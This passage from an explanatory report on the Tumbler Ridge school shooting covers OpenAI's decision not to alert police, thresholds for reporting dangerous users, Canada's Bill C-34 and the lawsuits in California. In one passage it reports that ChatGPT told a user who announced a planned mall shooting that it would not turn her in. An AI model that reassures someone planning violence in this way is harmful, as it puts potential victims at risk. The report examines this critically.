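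Canadian Occupational Safety reported that Andy Roszak of the Institute for Childhood Preparedness recommended several layers of security at school entrances and cameras covering car parks, and said school boards should prepare for attacks even in communities with few resources. This was general advice, not a finding about Tumbler Ridge. The Tumbler Ridge school is being demolished and rebuilt, and its students are using portable classrooms.

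### Who could examine the public bodies

By October the RCMP had completed more than 90 interviews with students, educators and first responders, and was still analysing material from social media and other digital platforms. It is investigating whether crimes were committed. The RCMP also has a stake in any findings about its own conduct, especially over the returned guns.

The California lawsuits and the privacy commissioner's order both concern OpenAI, so neither is well suited to finding out why the guns were returned or what care Van Rootselaar received after leaving hospital. A coroner's inquest could examine both questions. In British Columbia, an inquest jury hears evidence in public and can recommend changes, but it cannot find anyone legally responsible. A public inquiry could examine more, including how the police, health services and schools shared information. OpenAI has its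 own reason to draw attention to a Canadian inquest or inquiry, because it argues that the lawsuits belong in a Canadian court.

### What each party knew

The family, the police and the hospitals knew about Van Rootselaar's crises or the guns, but there is no public evidence that any of them knew she was planning a mass shooting. OpenAI and the other online companies had what she wrote but little or no information about her crises or the guns. Bryant allegedly knew about both the plan and the earlier fire. The table separates what the companies' staff are known to have read from what was only stored on their systems.

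| Party | What it knew or held | When | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Her crises, her interest in guns and the guns at home; knowledge of a plan unknown | From about 2022 | The guns' owner asked for them back |
| Police | Mental health calls; guns in the home | Last visit in spring 2025 | Seized guns, which later went back to their owner |
| Health services | Repeated crises; whether she disclosed violent plans is unknown | At least from 2023 | Treated her in hospital |
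| Other platforms | Stored posts, a mall-shooting game and the Discord messages; what staff had read is unknown | Discord messages about targets from August 2025 | Discord reported the messages after the attack |
| Bryant (alleged) | Talk of mass murder, then the school as a target | August 2025; 6 January 2026 | Sometimes tried to dissuade her, but also helped and did not report her |
| OpenAI | Staff reviewed violent conversations on the first account; the second was stored but unnoticed | June 2025; after the attack | Banned the first account; contacted police after the attack |

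## When a chatbot company should report a user to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account but decided that her case did not meet its criteria for telling the police. Neither Canada nor the United States had a general law requiring a chatbot company to report a user who talked about killing people, so OpenAI applied its own test. It has since loosened that test and says it would report the same account today. A bill before Canada's Parliament would make chatbot companies disclose how they make these decisions but, as introduced, would not require them to report anyone.

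### The 2025 threshold

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) quotes the test OpenAI used: an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". "Imminent" excludes an attack a user might carry out some day, and a plan without a date is hard to call imminent. "Credible" excludes threats the reviewer does not believe, such as a horror story, a joke or a boast by someone with no apparent means of acting on it. The harm also had to be physical and to someone else, so a threat to smash windows would not have qualified.

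OpenAI gave users a similar description in 2025. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, conversations about harming others went to a small team that could ban accounts. If reviewers found an imminent threat, OpenAI said it "may" refer the case to the police, so it did not promise to report even the cases that met this test. It handled conversations about suicide and self-harm separately.

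A test of imminence works well for a man who writes that he is driving to his ex-wife's house with a gun, but badly for mass shootings, which people often plan for months. According to the FBI, Van Rootselaar was discussing targets by August 2025, and she attacked in February 2026. Her threat may have been credible for half a year and imminent only in the last days or hours. A user may also never type the date of a planned attack, so a reviewer who requires one may never report the threat.

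It is also hard for a chatbot company to judge whether a threat is credible. That depends on whether the user has weapons, has been violent before or is in a crisis, and the company knows only what the user has typed. The police can check these things only if someone gives them the user's name.

### What the law allowed and required

The main American law restricting when some online companies may disclose the contents of their customers' messages is the Stored Communications Act. Its emergency exception lets a company give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay. It is debatable whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. The exception refers to American authorities, so a cautious company might have sent a report about a Canadian user through the FBI.

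Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has a similar exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. A company that uses it must promptly tell the person concerned in writing, which could alert someone dangerous. Another provision, which doesn't require this notice, lets a company give information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime someone is about to commit.

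The exceptions in privacy law therefore allowed OpenAI to report an emergency but did not require it to. They also help explain the company's threshold of imminent and serious harm, which is close to what the emergency exceptions clearly allow. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, uses the Tumbler Ridge case to argue for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. The California lawsuits raise the question of whether a court should recognise a duty to warn without such a law.

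Companies must report child sexual abuse material under separate laws in Canada and the United States. OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews them and passes them on to the police. It was already doing this in the first half of 2025, when its staff were also deciding what to do about Van Rootselaar. Compulsory reporting is easier to apply to this material than to violent threats because possessing it is usually a crime in itself, so the company does not have to predict what the user will do. The clearing house is still a useful model for handling threats. A similar body could employ people trained to assess them, and the police would receive fewer reports about users who are only writing fiction.

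The European Union already has a broader rule. Under its Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The threat need not be imminent. It is debatable whether the rule applies to chatbots, and the Act covers services offered to people in the EU, not in British Columbia.

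### How many reports would be wrong

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly report harmless people. In an invented example, a chatbot has 800 million users, 80 of whom are planning an attack. An automated filter flags 72 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and decide which users to report.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning an attack |
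|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 80 | About 800 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the filter | 72 | About 80,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Reported after human review | 65 | 800 | About 1 in 13 |

In this example, about 12 of every 13 people reported to the police are not going to attack anyone, and 15 of the 80 people planning attacks are not reported. This happens even with a very good filter, which finds nine in ten of the planners, and very good reviewers, who dismiss 99% of the false alarms.

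The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the reviewers reported only 80 harmless people instead of 800, almost half of their reports would be right. If the company told them to report more readily, they might catch 70 planners instead of 65 but also report 4,000 harmless people instead of 800, and then about one report in 58 would be right.

The calculation gives the number of mistakes but not how much harm each one does. If the police could deal with most reports through a short, polite conversation, a good chance of preventing a massacre might justify 12 unnecessary visits. If such visits often went badly, the same ratio would be much harder to defend.

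It also cannot settle whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar. The strongest objection to mass reporting concerns the 80,000 people flagged by a machine, but OpenAI's staff had already reviewed her account, and about a dozen of them reportedly discussed what to do. One in 13 is an average over everyone the imaginary reviewers report, and a reviewer who reads a real account can judge that user's risk more accurately. A user who has named a mall, claimed to have weapons and written that she is going to attack is far more likely to be dangerous than one who has written a bloody story.

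How far that applies to June 2025 depends on how much of the account the reviewers read, which is not public. If the plaintiffs are right that trained investigators recommended reporting her, the people best able to compare her with other cases had already noticed that she stood out.

### The argument for more reporting

Threat assessment relies on combining information that different people hold. A teacher may have heard a remark, a parent may know about a gun, and the police may have a record of earlier calls. Each piece can look minor on its own. The specialists who told Follman that chatbots can speed up an attacker's planning have reason to want information from chatbot companies too, since some people now tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else.

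This supports a lower threshold for reporting. If a company must be sure a threat is credible before it calls the police, it has to do the part of the assessment it is least equipped to do. It could instead report when a trained reviewer has a serious concern, and leave the police to find out whether the user has weapons. This approach fits Tumbler Ridge unusually well, because the company had messages about mass violence and the police already knew the household.

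Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants the law to require reporting. One reason to prefer a law to company policy is that reporting can hurt the company, while the public gets most of the benefit. A report may bring bad publicity and make other customers feel watched, whereas a decision not to report usually stays secret. A legal duty would apply equally to competitors, so no company would lose customers by being more careful than the rest. It would also help an employee who wants to call the police but has a reluctant manager.

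A badly written duty to report could make things worse. If a company faced a penalty for every attacker it missed and none for reporting harmless people, its safest legal course would be to forward almost everything. In the invented example, the police could receive tens of thousands of names, including 72 planners. A duty that applied only after a human reviewer had found a serious risk would avoid much of this, but it would give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

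### The argument against

Geist's op-ed called for the companies to be more transparent rather than to report more users to the police. People use chatbots to discuss their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, partly because no person seems to be listening. A rule that sends more of those conversations to the police would make a private service more like an informant.

However, OpenAI was already scanning conversations for violence when it flagged Van Rootselaar, and its staff were reading some of them, so users had lost that much privacy whether or not the company ever called the police. A lower threshold for reporting users would add a different harm, because the police can search a home, detain someone and keep a record for years. For a harmless teenager who writes violent stories, that would be far worse than a ban by OpenAI.

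Police visits to people in crisis can also be dangerous. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, after going to her home to check on her wellbeing. Officers would probably be more tense when responding to a report about mass violence than to a request for a wellbeing check, and guns in the house would make any misunderstanding more dangerous. Mentally ill people would be at particular risk, since they may be more likely to alarm a reviewer and to react badly to police.

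The third objection is that people would stop asking for help. Someone who has unwanted violent thoughts but would never act on them may not tell a chatbot for fear of the police, and after a bad experience may not tell a doctor either. People who do intend to kill could learn to keep quiet or move to a service that does not monitor its users. Van Rootselaar cared about the risk of being reported. She asked Bryant whether Bryant would report her, and on her second account she told ChatGPT about the ban.

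It is hard to say how much the fear of being reported would stop users from talking to a chatbot. Van Rootselaar kept writing about violence after a ban had shown her that OpenAI could see her conversations, which suggests that some dangerous users would go on talking. A frightened user with no violent intentions may be easier to deter than she was.

Some of these problems would be smaller if companies could alert someone other than the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes two such options. Since autumn 2025, the company has been able to notify parents with linked accounts when it detects that their child may be in acute distress, and in April 2026 it was preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Both were designed mainly for users who might need support. They are riskier when the user wants to kill someone, because the person who receives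 the warning may also be a target. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother before the school shooting.

### What the RCMP could have done

A report in June 2025 would have given the RCMP several options, though none was certain to prevent an attack eight months later. Officers could have gone to the house and spoken to Van Rootselaar and her mother. They could also have taken Van Rootselaar to a doctor under the Mental Health Act if she appeared to have a mental disorder and seemed likely to endanger someone. Officers may rely on information from others as well as their own observations, so they could have considered her messages.

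The police could also have applied for a warrant to seize weapons for safety reasons, although the guns in the home legally belonged to somebody else. Another possibility was a peace bond, a court order that sets conditions on a person, such as staying away from weapons, without convicting them of a crime. A criminal charge would have been less certain because she had typed her threats to a chatbot and had not sent them to a victim.

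The most useful step for investigators might have been to ask for the rest of the shooter's conversations. With a court order, they could have read everything on her first account, including any messages the reviewers had not opened, and compared it with what they knew about the guns and her earlier crises.

A report would have helped less if OpenAI had sent only a few violent stories and an email address. Van Rootselaar could have told the officers that the stories were fiction, and they might have believed her. Earlier police visits and hospital stays had not resolved her problems. According to the FBI, the preparations began only in November, so a search in June would not have found a plan for the school. But officers who knew about the messages would have had a reason to ask different questions the next time anyone called about her, and her family might have learned what she was writing.

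### What OpenAI promised in February

Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the attack. Three other ministers attended: Marc Miller, Gary Anandasangaree and the justice minister, Sean Fraser. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, Fraser said afterwards that if changes did not come "very quickly, the government's going to be making changes". The ministers threatened to use two planned bills, on privacy and online harms.

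OpenAI replied in its letter of 26 February that it had already loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police "several months ago", with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under these criteria, it says, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

The date of that change matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria in autumn 2025, it had a better test and an old case that met it months before the killings. It could have applied the new test to the accounts it had recently banned for violence, but the letter does not mention any such review. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

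Solomon soon asked for a review of that kind. He told Altman that he wanted OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to send each to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The request was reasonable after a missed case, but very broad. Messages are flagged before a human reviews them, so most probably came from harmless people. Starting with users whom OpenAI had banned for violence would have produced a much shorter list.

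At the ministers' request, OpenAI also promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. Two days after the attack, the company had asked the provincial government how to reach the RCMP. A direct contact saves time once a company has decided to report a user, but it would have made no difference in June 2025, when OpenAI decided not to make a report.

The company also made promises about local helplines and about detecting people who return after a ban. It offered to work with the government and other AI companies on common practices for referrals, with special attention to young people. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reported that David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, said Altman had also agreed to meet him.

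### The apology and the new threshold

In a letter to Tumbler Ridge published on 24 April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account OpenAI had banned in June, DW reported. He went beyond expressing sympathy by apologising for something the company did not do. He did not say in that sentence that anyone had misapplied the rules, or mention the second account. The apology is consistent with OpenAI's position that its staff followed a test that was too strict.

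Four days later OpenAI published its post on community safety, which describes the process in more detail than the February letter. Trained staff assess a flagged conversation together with the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They pass on the most worrying cases for a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", which the post does not list. If OpenAI then finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

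| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk required | Imminent and credible, of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible, of harm to others |
| Target, means and timing | Missing details apparently counted against a referral | The user need not state them |
| Difficult cases | Reviewed by OpenAI staff | Mental health and behavioural experts help |
| If the case meets the test | OpenAI "may" refer it | OpenAI notifies the police |

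The new threshold differs less from the old one than some headlines suggested. A risk still has to be imminent, but reviewers can now infer that it is from other signs, for example if a user's fantasies become more specific or she mentions getting a weapon. That should help with users who are careful or vague. It may not help with someone who clearly intends to attack next year, unless reviewers interpret "imminent" loosely.

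OpenAI has said it would now report the account it banned in June 2025, which suggests that it interprets "imminent" loosely. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, and there is no public evidence that she had a date in mind in June. If her account meets the new test, "imminent" no longer means that an attack is days away. OpenAI could replace the word to give users a clearer and more honest account of when it might report them.

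Few figures on referrals to the police are public. In late October 2026 OpenAI put the number at more than 200, according to the headline of Bot Mutiny's report on the company's new limits for teenagers. To judge how well the new test works, outsiders would also need to know how many cases the reviewers considered, how many reports the police acted on and how many of the people reported turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI's first report on preventing violence, promised for early 2027, could include some of those numbers.

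Other large technology companies also decide for themselves whether to report a user. Under its policy on government requests, Google may give information to the authorities if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and it lists school shootings as an example. Meta's rules on violent content provide for working with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Neither policy explicitly requires the harm to be imminent. Both cover many services and were not written specifically for chatbots. Because each company uses its own judgment, one might report a chatbot user whom another would not.

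### Bill C-34

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would set safety duties for social media and AI chatbots and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce them. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content, respond to crises and stop their products from encouraging violence, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

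The bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), is more specific about crises. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation, then direct the user to a crisis service that is open at that moment and where they can talk to a person. The threat does not have to be imminent or credible.

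The bill's rule would have applied when Van Rootselaar wrote that she was going to commit a shooting at West Edmonton Mall. ChatGPT replied that it would not turn her in. Under the bill, it would have had to end the exchange and refer her to a crisis service, where a worker might have become worried enough to call the police. She could also have ignored the referral. The rule might not have covered her messages about enjoying violent thoughts, which did not state an intention to act, or the stories she wrote with the chatbot.

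As introduced, the bill's duties for chatbots do not require a company to report a dangerous user. Each company would instead have to tell the Commission what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies it contacted and the circumstances. The published version would leave out the circumstances to protect investigations. This is close to the transparency Geist called for in his title. The Commission could see whether a company had set its threshold too high, although a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

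The bill's threshold for these disclosures is lower than OpenAI's. It covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, and it does not mention imminence. Parliament could make disclosure a duty by requiring companies to notify the police whenever they find such content. The bill also lets regulations add measures for dealing with users who say they intend to kill. That wording looks broad enough to include a report to the police, but a company would probably challenge such an important duty if it appeared only in a regulation.

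Bill C-34 has two gaps relevant to Tumbler Ridge. It would require social media companies to keep violent or terrorist content for a year after removing it, but its division on chatbots contains no similar duty to preserve conversations. The bill's duties also do not apply to private messaging, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler. They would therefore probably not cover Van Rootselaar's Discord messages to Bryant, which were the most specific warnings before the attack.

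Osler also notes that companies would not have to search for harmful content on their own initiative. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar through a filter it had chosen to run. A competitor that ran no such searches would have very little to report and could truthfully say it knew of no threats.

An opinion piece in the Epoch Times, also published by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, predicts the opposite. It argues that vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. That is plausible for large companies, whose lawyers may see reporting as a way to reduce legal risk. But the bill does not penalise a company for failing to report, so the pressure would be indirect.

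Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said the bill was urgently needed but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

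### Where the Canadian response stands

In response to the September *Mother Jones* article, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A compulsory reporting law would cover what a company does after it discovers a dangerous user, while a criminal offence could also cover what its chatbot tells that user.

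Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026) pointed out in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether Carney meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

Bill C-34 has not become law. After several days of debate in October, it went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. According to Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, much of the debate was about a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Miller, the minister responsible, appeared before the committee on 1 December. Geist testified the same day and concentrated on the ban, online hate and the many questions the bill leaves to regulations (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media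 Act*).

Jacob Mantle, a Conservative member of Parliament, told the House that the government estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. If the bill passed in early 2027, detailed rules for chatbots might not be in place until 2028. Until then, OpenAI can change its threshold for referring users to police again without outside approval.

Privacy commissioners already have some power over OpenAI. The federal commissioner and the commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec opened a joint investigation of ChatGPT in 2023, before the attack, over questions about consent and personal data. British Columbia's commissioner has since ordered OpenAI to produce documents that might show how it weighed a user's privacy against other people's safety, but OpenAI was contesting that order in October, The Canadian Press reported.

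## The lawsuits and the courts

No law clearly required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in 2025, so the victims are asking the courts to hold the company responsible. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced at least 38 lawsuits in the federal court in San Francisco. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has since ordered most of the quoted ChatGPT conversations released. She must also decide whether the cases belong in California, but the press had reported no ruling on that by 8 December.

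### Who sued, and where

The family of Maya Gebala, the wounded 12-year-old, filed the first claim on 9 March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court. Seven weeks later, they and six other families sued in California. It is unclear whether Maya's family formally ended the March claim, but the litigation over her injuries has since gone ahead in San Francisco. OpenAI can still cite the March claim as a sign that the family once considered a British Columbia court suitable.

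| Date in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Court | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Maya Gebala's family | Supreme Court of British Columbia | 1 |
| 29 April | Families of seven people killed or injured, including Maya | US District Court, Northern District of California | 7 |
| 2 September | Students and staff who were at the school | Same | 30 |
| 21 September | The province of British Columbia | Same | 1 |

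In the April complaints, the families call ChatGPT's design inherently dangerous and object to OpenAI's decision not to warn police, according to Field's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (2026). The September plaintiffs make similar claims. They include a principal and several teachers, including grade 7 teacher Deidre Rushlow, OPB reported. Only two people survived gunshot wounds, so most of the 30 plaintiffs are presumably claiming for psychological harm.

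These are separate lawsuits, not a class action in which a few people represent everyone. One judge can decide the questions the lawsuits share, but each plaintiff would have to prove their own losses.

Jay Edelson, founder of the American law firm Edelson PC, is the lead lawyer for the victims and their families. He works with a Vancouver firm, Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, which announced the September lawsuits (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The plaintiffs want damages, and Maya's lawyers also want a court order changing how OpenAI deals with users it has banned over violence.

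### The province's claim

Niki Sharma, then attorney general, announced the province's lawsuit on Monday 21 September (Mall 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). Bot Mutiny later dated the lawsuit to October, but news reports from September confirm the earlier date. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province adopted the families' central allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell police. Other public bodies appear to have joined the claim, since Bot Mutiny refers to the complaint of the "British Columbia entities".

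A government can try to recover what an attack cost the public, but it cannot claim for a family's grief. The public costs in Tumbler Ridge include medical treatment, the emergency response and a new school. British Columbia's Health Care Costs Recovery Act lets the province sue a wrongdoer for the past and future cost of an injured person's care. Care for Maya's brain injury alone could cost millions of dollars. The other costs may be harder to recover, because courts are often reluctant to make a wrongdoer pay for ordinary public services such as policing.

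### The failed mediation

Before the September lawsuits, OpenAI took part in mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate a settlement but cannot impose one. David Eby, then premier, said on 3 September that the company had walked away from the mediation, according to CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He called that decision inexcusable and disgraceful and blamed it for the 30 new lawsuits.

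OpenAI did not directly address the mediation in its public comments from the same week. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR on 2 September that the company had approached the litigation with respect for the victims and would "continue to engage in good faith with that process". He neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI had ended the talks. Mediation is normally confidential, which limits what either side can say about it.

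In the same remarks, Eby sided with the plaintiffs, giving them his government's full support and saying the province intended to join them as long as this did not get in the families' way, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). "Walking away" is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have refused to negotiate, or it may have made a final offer that the families thought too low.

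The dispute over where to hold the trials may have made a settlement harder. By 2 September, the day before Eby spoke, OpenAI was asking to move the cases to Canada, where damages are usually lower. If it expected to succeed, it would have had less reason to pay what a Californian jury might award.

### Why Canadians would sue in California

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so the federal court there clearly has power over it. American federal courts can hear foreigners' claims against Americans when more than $75,000 is at stake. The plaintiffs could also have tried to sue in Canada, as Maya's family first did, but the two countries' legal systems differ in ways that matter to them.

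| | British Columbia | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and suffering | Capped at somewhat more than C$450,000 | No general cap under California law |
| Death of a child | Parents can recover little beyond financial losses | Parents can also claim for lost love and companionship |
| Punitive damages | Rare and usually modest | Can be several times the other damages |
| Jury | Possible, but judges decide most civil cases alone | Either side can insist on one in a claim for damages |
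| Questioning company staff before trial | Usually one representative | Up to ten witnesses for each side, or more with permission |
| Legal costs | The loser usually pays part of the winner's | Each side usually pays its own |

The difference is greatest for parents whose children died. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act mainly compensates relatives for financial losses. Because a 12-year-old does not support a family financially, the child's parents could win their case and receive very little. California law does not compensate for grief either, but it allows a jury to award damages for the loss of the relationship.

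The difference is smaller for Maya, because she could recover the full cost of future care and lost earnings in either country. Canada's cap covers only pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life. Its Supreme Court set the cap at C$100,000 in 1978, and the amount has risen with inflation.

Even in a California trial, though, the court might not use California law to set damages, because courts sometimes apply another place's law. OpenAI can argue that British Columbia's rules should apply because the deaths happened there. *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) helps the plaintiffs. In that case, a Mexican family sued Californian drivers over a fatal crash, and California's Supreme Court refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages, reasoning that Mexico had set the limit to protect defendants who lived in Mexico. The same reasoning could apply to a Californian company, but unlike the Tumbler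 Ridge killings, that crash happened in California.

The rules on evidence may matter as much as the money, because the plaintiffs' most serious allegation is about a private decision by somebody senior to overrule the investigators. To prove it, they would want to question the reviewers, the investigators, Kwon and Chris Lehane separately under oath and compare their answers. American procedure lets them do this before trial. In British Columbia, they could question Altman because he is a defendant, but they could usually question only one person on the company's behalf and would need a judge's permission to question other witnesses. Both systems would require OpenAI to hand over relevant documents.

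### How a court decides whether a case belongs elsewhere

OpenAI's request relies on a rule called *forum non conveniens*, Latin for "an unsuitable court". It lets a judge dismiss a case if another country's courts are better placed to hear it, even though the judge's own court has the power to do so. The defendant has to argue for dismissal. The federal appeals court for California has called the rule an exceptional tool that judges should use sparingly.

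The judge first asks whether another court is available. A court usually is if the defendant can be sued there, and defendants often meet this requirement by promising to accept that court's authority. The British Columbia court would need to have authority over both OpenAI and Altman.

The other court must also be adequate, meaning that it can offer a real remedy, though normally a smaller one is enough. In the leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a plane crash in Scotland killed the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. Their representative sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, where the law was more generous. The US Supreme Court allowed the case to be dismissed in favour of the Scottish courts and held that less favourable law abroad should not ordinarily carry much weight. The more generous damages that attract the Tumbler Ridge families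 to California are therefore unlikely to keep the cases there.

Federal judges have often accepted Canadian courts as adequate. The families' best objection would be that a parent who can recover almost nothing has no real remedy, but that argument is hard to win under *Piper*.

If another court is available and adequate, the judge weighs private and public interests. The private interests are where the witnesses and documents are, whether a court can force unwilling witnesses to testify, what a trial would cost, and how easily the winner could enforce a judgment. The public interests include each place's interest in the dispute, the court's familiarity with the law it would apply, and the burden on local judges and jurors. The judge starts by favoring the court the plaintiff chose, but less strongly if the plaintiff is foreign, because a court cannot assume that a foreign plaintiff chose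 it for convenience.

### OpenAI's case for British Columbia

OpenAI argues that most of the people who could explain the attack are in British Columbia and that a Californian court cannot order them to testify. Its motion lists the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

This is a serious practical problem, particularly for OpenAI's defence. The company will want to show that other failures led to the killings, such as the return of the guns or gaps in Van Rootselaar's care. It needs police and medical witnesses to do that, and they have little reason to volunteer. An American judge can ask a Canadian court to take their evidence, but the process is slow and may produce a transcript instead of live testimony before the jury. In British Columbia, OpenAI could also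 try to bring other parties into the case and make them share the damages. The US Supreme Court gave weight to the ability to bring in other parties in *Piper*.

On the public interests, OpenAI argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. It says the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also expects the lawsuits to overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices".

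Some of these points are weaker than they sound. Canada's gun laws are mostly federal, and the RCMP is a federal force, although it polices Tumbler Ridge for the province. OpenAI told the court that "British Columbia courts and jurors" were best suited to the issues, but a judge without a jury would probably hear the cases there.

OpenAI has also contested the authority of Ontario's courts to hear a copyright lawsuit by Canadian news publishers. In November the province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal and let the case proceed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). OpenAI's position there is not necessarily inconsistent with its position in the shooting lawsuits, because a copyright dispute about training a model involves different evidence from a shooting. The Ontario ruling helps OpenAI in one respect,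 since it is recent evidence that a Canadian court can hear a case against the company.

### The case for staying in California

The plaintiffs' case is mainly about what OpenAI did. Edelson told NPR that the victims' lives were destroyed "all based on decisions made by people at OpenAI". If those decisions were made at the company's headquarters, the court in San Francisco is more likely to be able to compel testimony from the people who designed ChatGPT, reviewed the first account and decided against a referral. This matters most for former employees, because OpenAI cannot instruct them to appear in Canada.

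Each side can therefore name important witnesses whom the other's preferred court could not easily compel to testify. American law reduces the plaintiffs' problem somewhat, because a federal court can order a person in the United States to give evidence for a foreign case. If the lawsuits moved, the plaintiffs could apply separately for such an order to question former OpenAI staff.

Some of the most important evidence about the months before the attack is in the United States, and OpenAI's list of witnesses in British Columbia leaves it out. James Cody Bryant, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring with Van Rootselaar, is in custody in Washington State. The FBI has investigated the messages the two exchanged on Discord, which is based in San Francisco.

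OpenAI told the court that British Columbia had the stronger interest in these cases, but about three weeks after that motion became public, the province itself sued in California. This choice is not conclusive, because the interests of a government suing for money may differ from those of the public or the province's courts. The province also has a reason to prefer a trial about OpenAI's decisions to one about its own hospitals and schools. But its decision to sue in California makes it harder to argue that a trial there would intrude on British Columbia's affairs.

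Corley may have hinted at how she sees the cases in her December order on secrecy, where she wrote that "a central issue in these cases is ChatGPT's responses" to a user who had identified herself as a troubled minor. If those responses are the centre of the dispute, much of the important evidence is on OpenAI's computers. But she was not deciding where the trials should take place, and a case can have more than one central issue.

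On the public evidence, OpenAI should be able to show that British Columbia has an available and adequate court. The balance of interests is a much closer question. *Piper* is a strong precedent for the company because it also involved foreign deaths and American manufacturers. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can answer that their claims depend less on where the killings happened than on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided eight months earlier.

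If Corley agrees with OpenAI, she can attach conditions to the dismissal. Judges often require a defendant to accept the foreign court's authority, give up any defence that the new claim is too late, and produce its documents. British Columbia generally gives people two years to sue, and the period usually doesn't run while a plaintiff is a child, so the plaintiffs would probably have time to start again. Doing so would still delay their case by months, and they would lose the advantages that brought them to California.

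### OpenAI's motions and their dates

Reports of OpenAI's attempts to end the lawsuits are confusing because the company has made more than one kind of request:

- **2 September:** MLex reports the request to send the cases to Canada, on the same day that the 30 new plaintiffs sue.
- **18 September:** Weichel reports that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions with the same aim. The number suggests that it was answering the new lawsuits as well.
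- **19 November:** OpenAI has asked Corley to throw the cases out and keep the conversations sealed, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. This request includes a free-speech argument, so it concerns whether the claims are valid and not only where a court should hear them.
- **7 December:** A less heavily redacted version of OpenAI's request to dismiss becomes public, according to IT之家.

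Bot Mutiny, following TechCrunch, dated OpenAI's request for dismissal to 7 December, but McIntyre's article confirms that a request already existed in November. The December date is therefore probably when the document was published. Using the later date makes the motion look like a response to Corley's 3 December order on the conversations.

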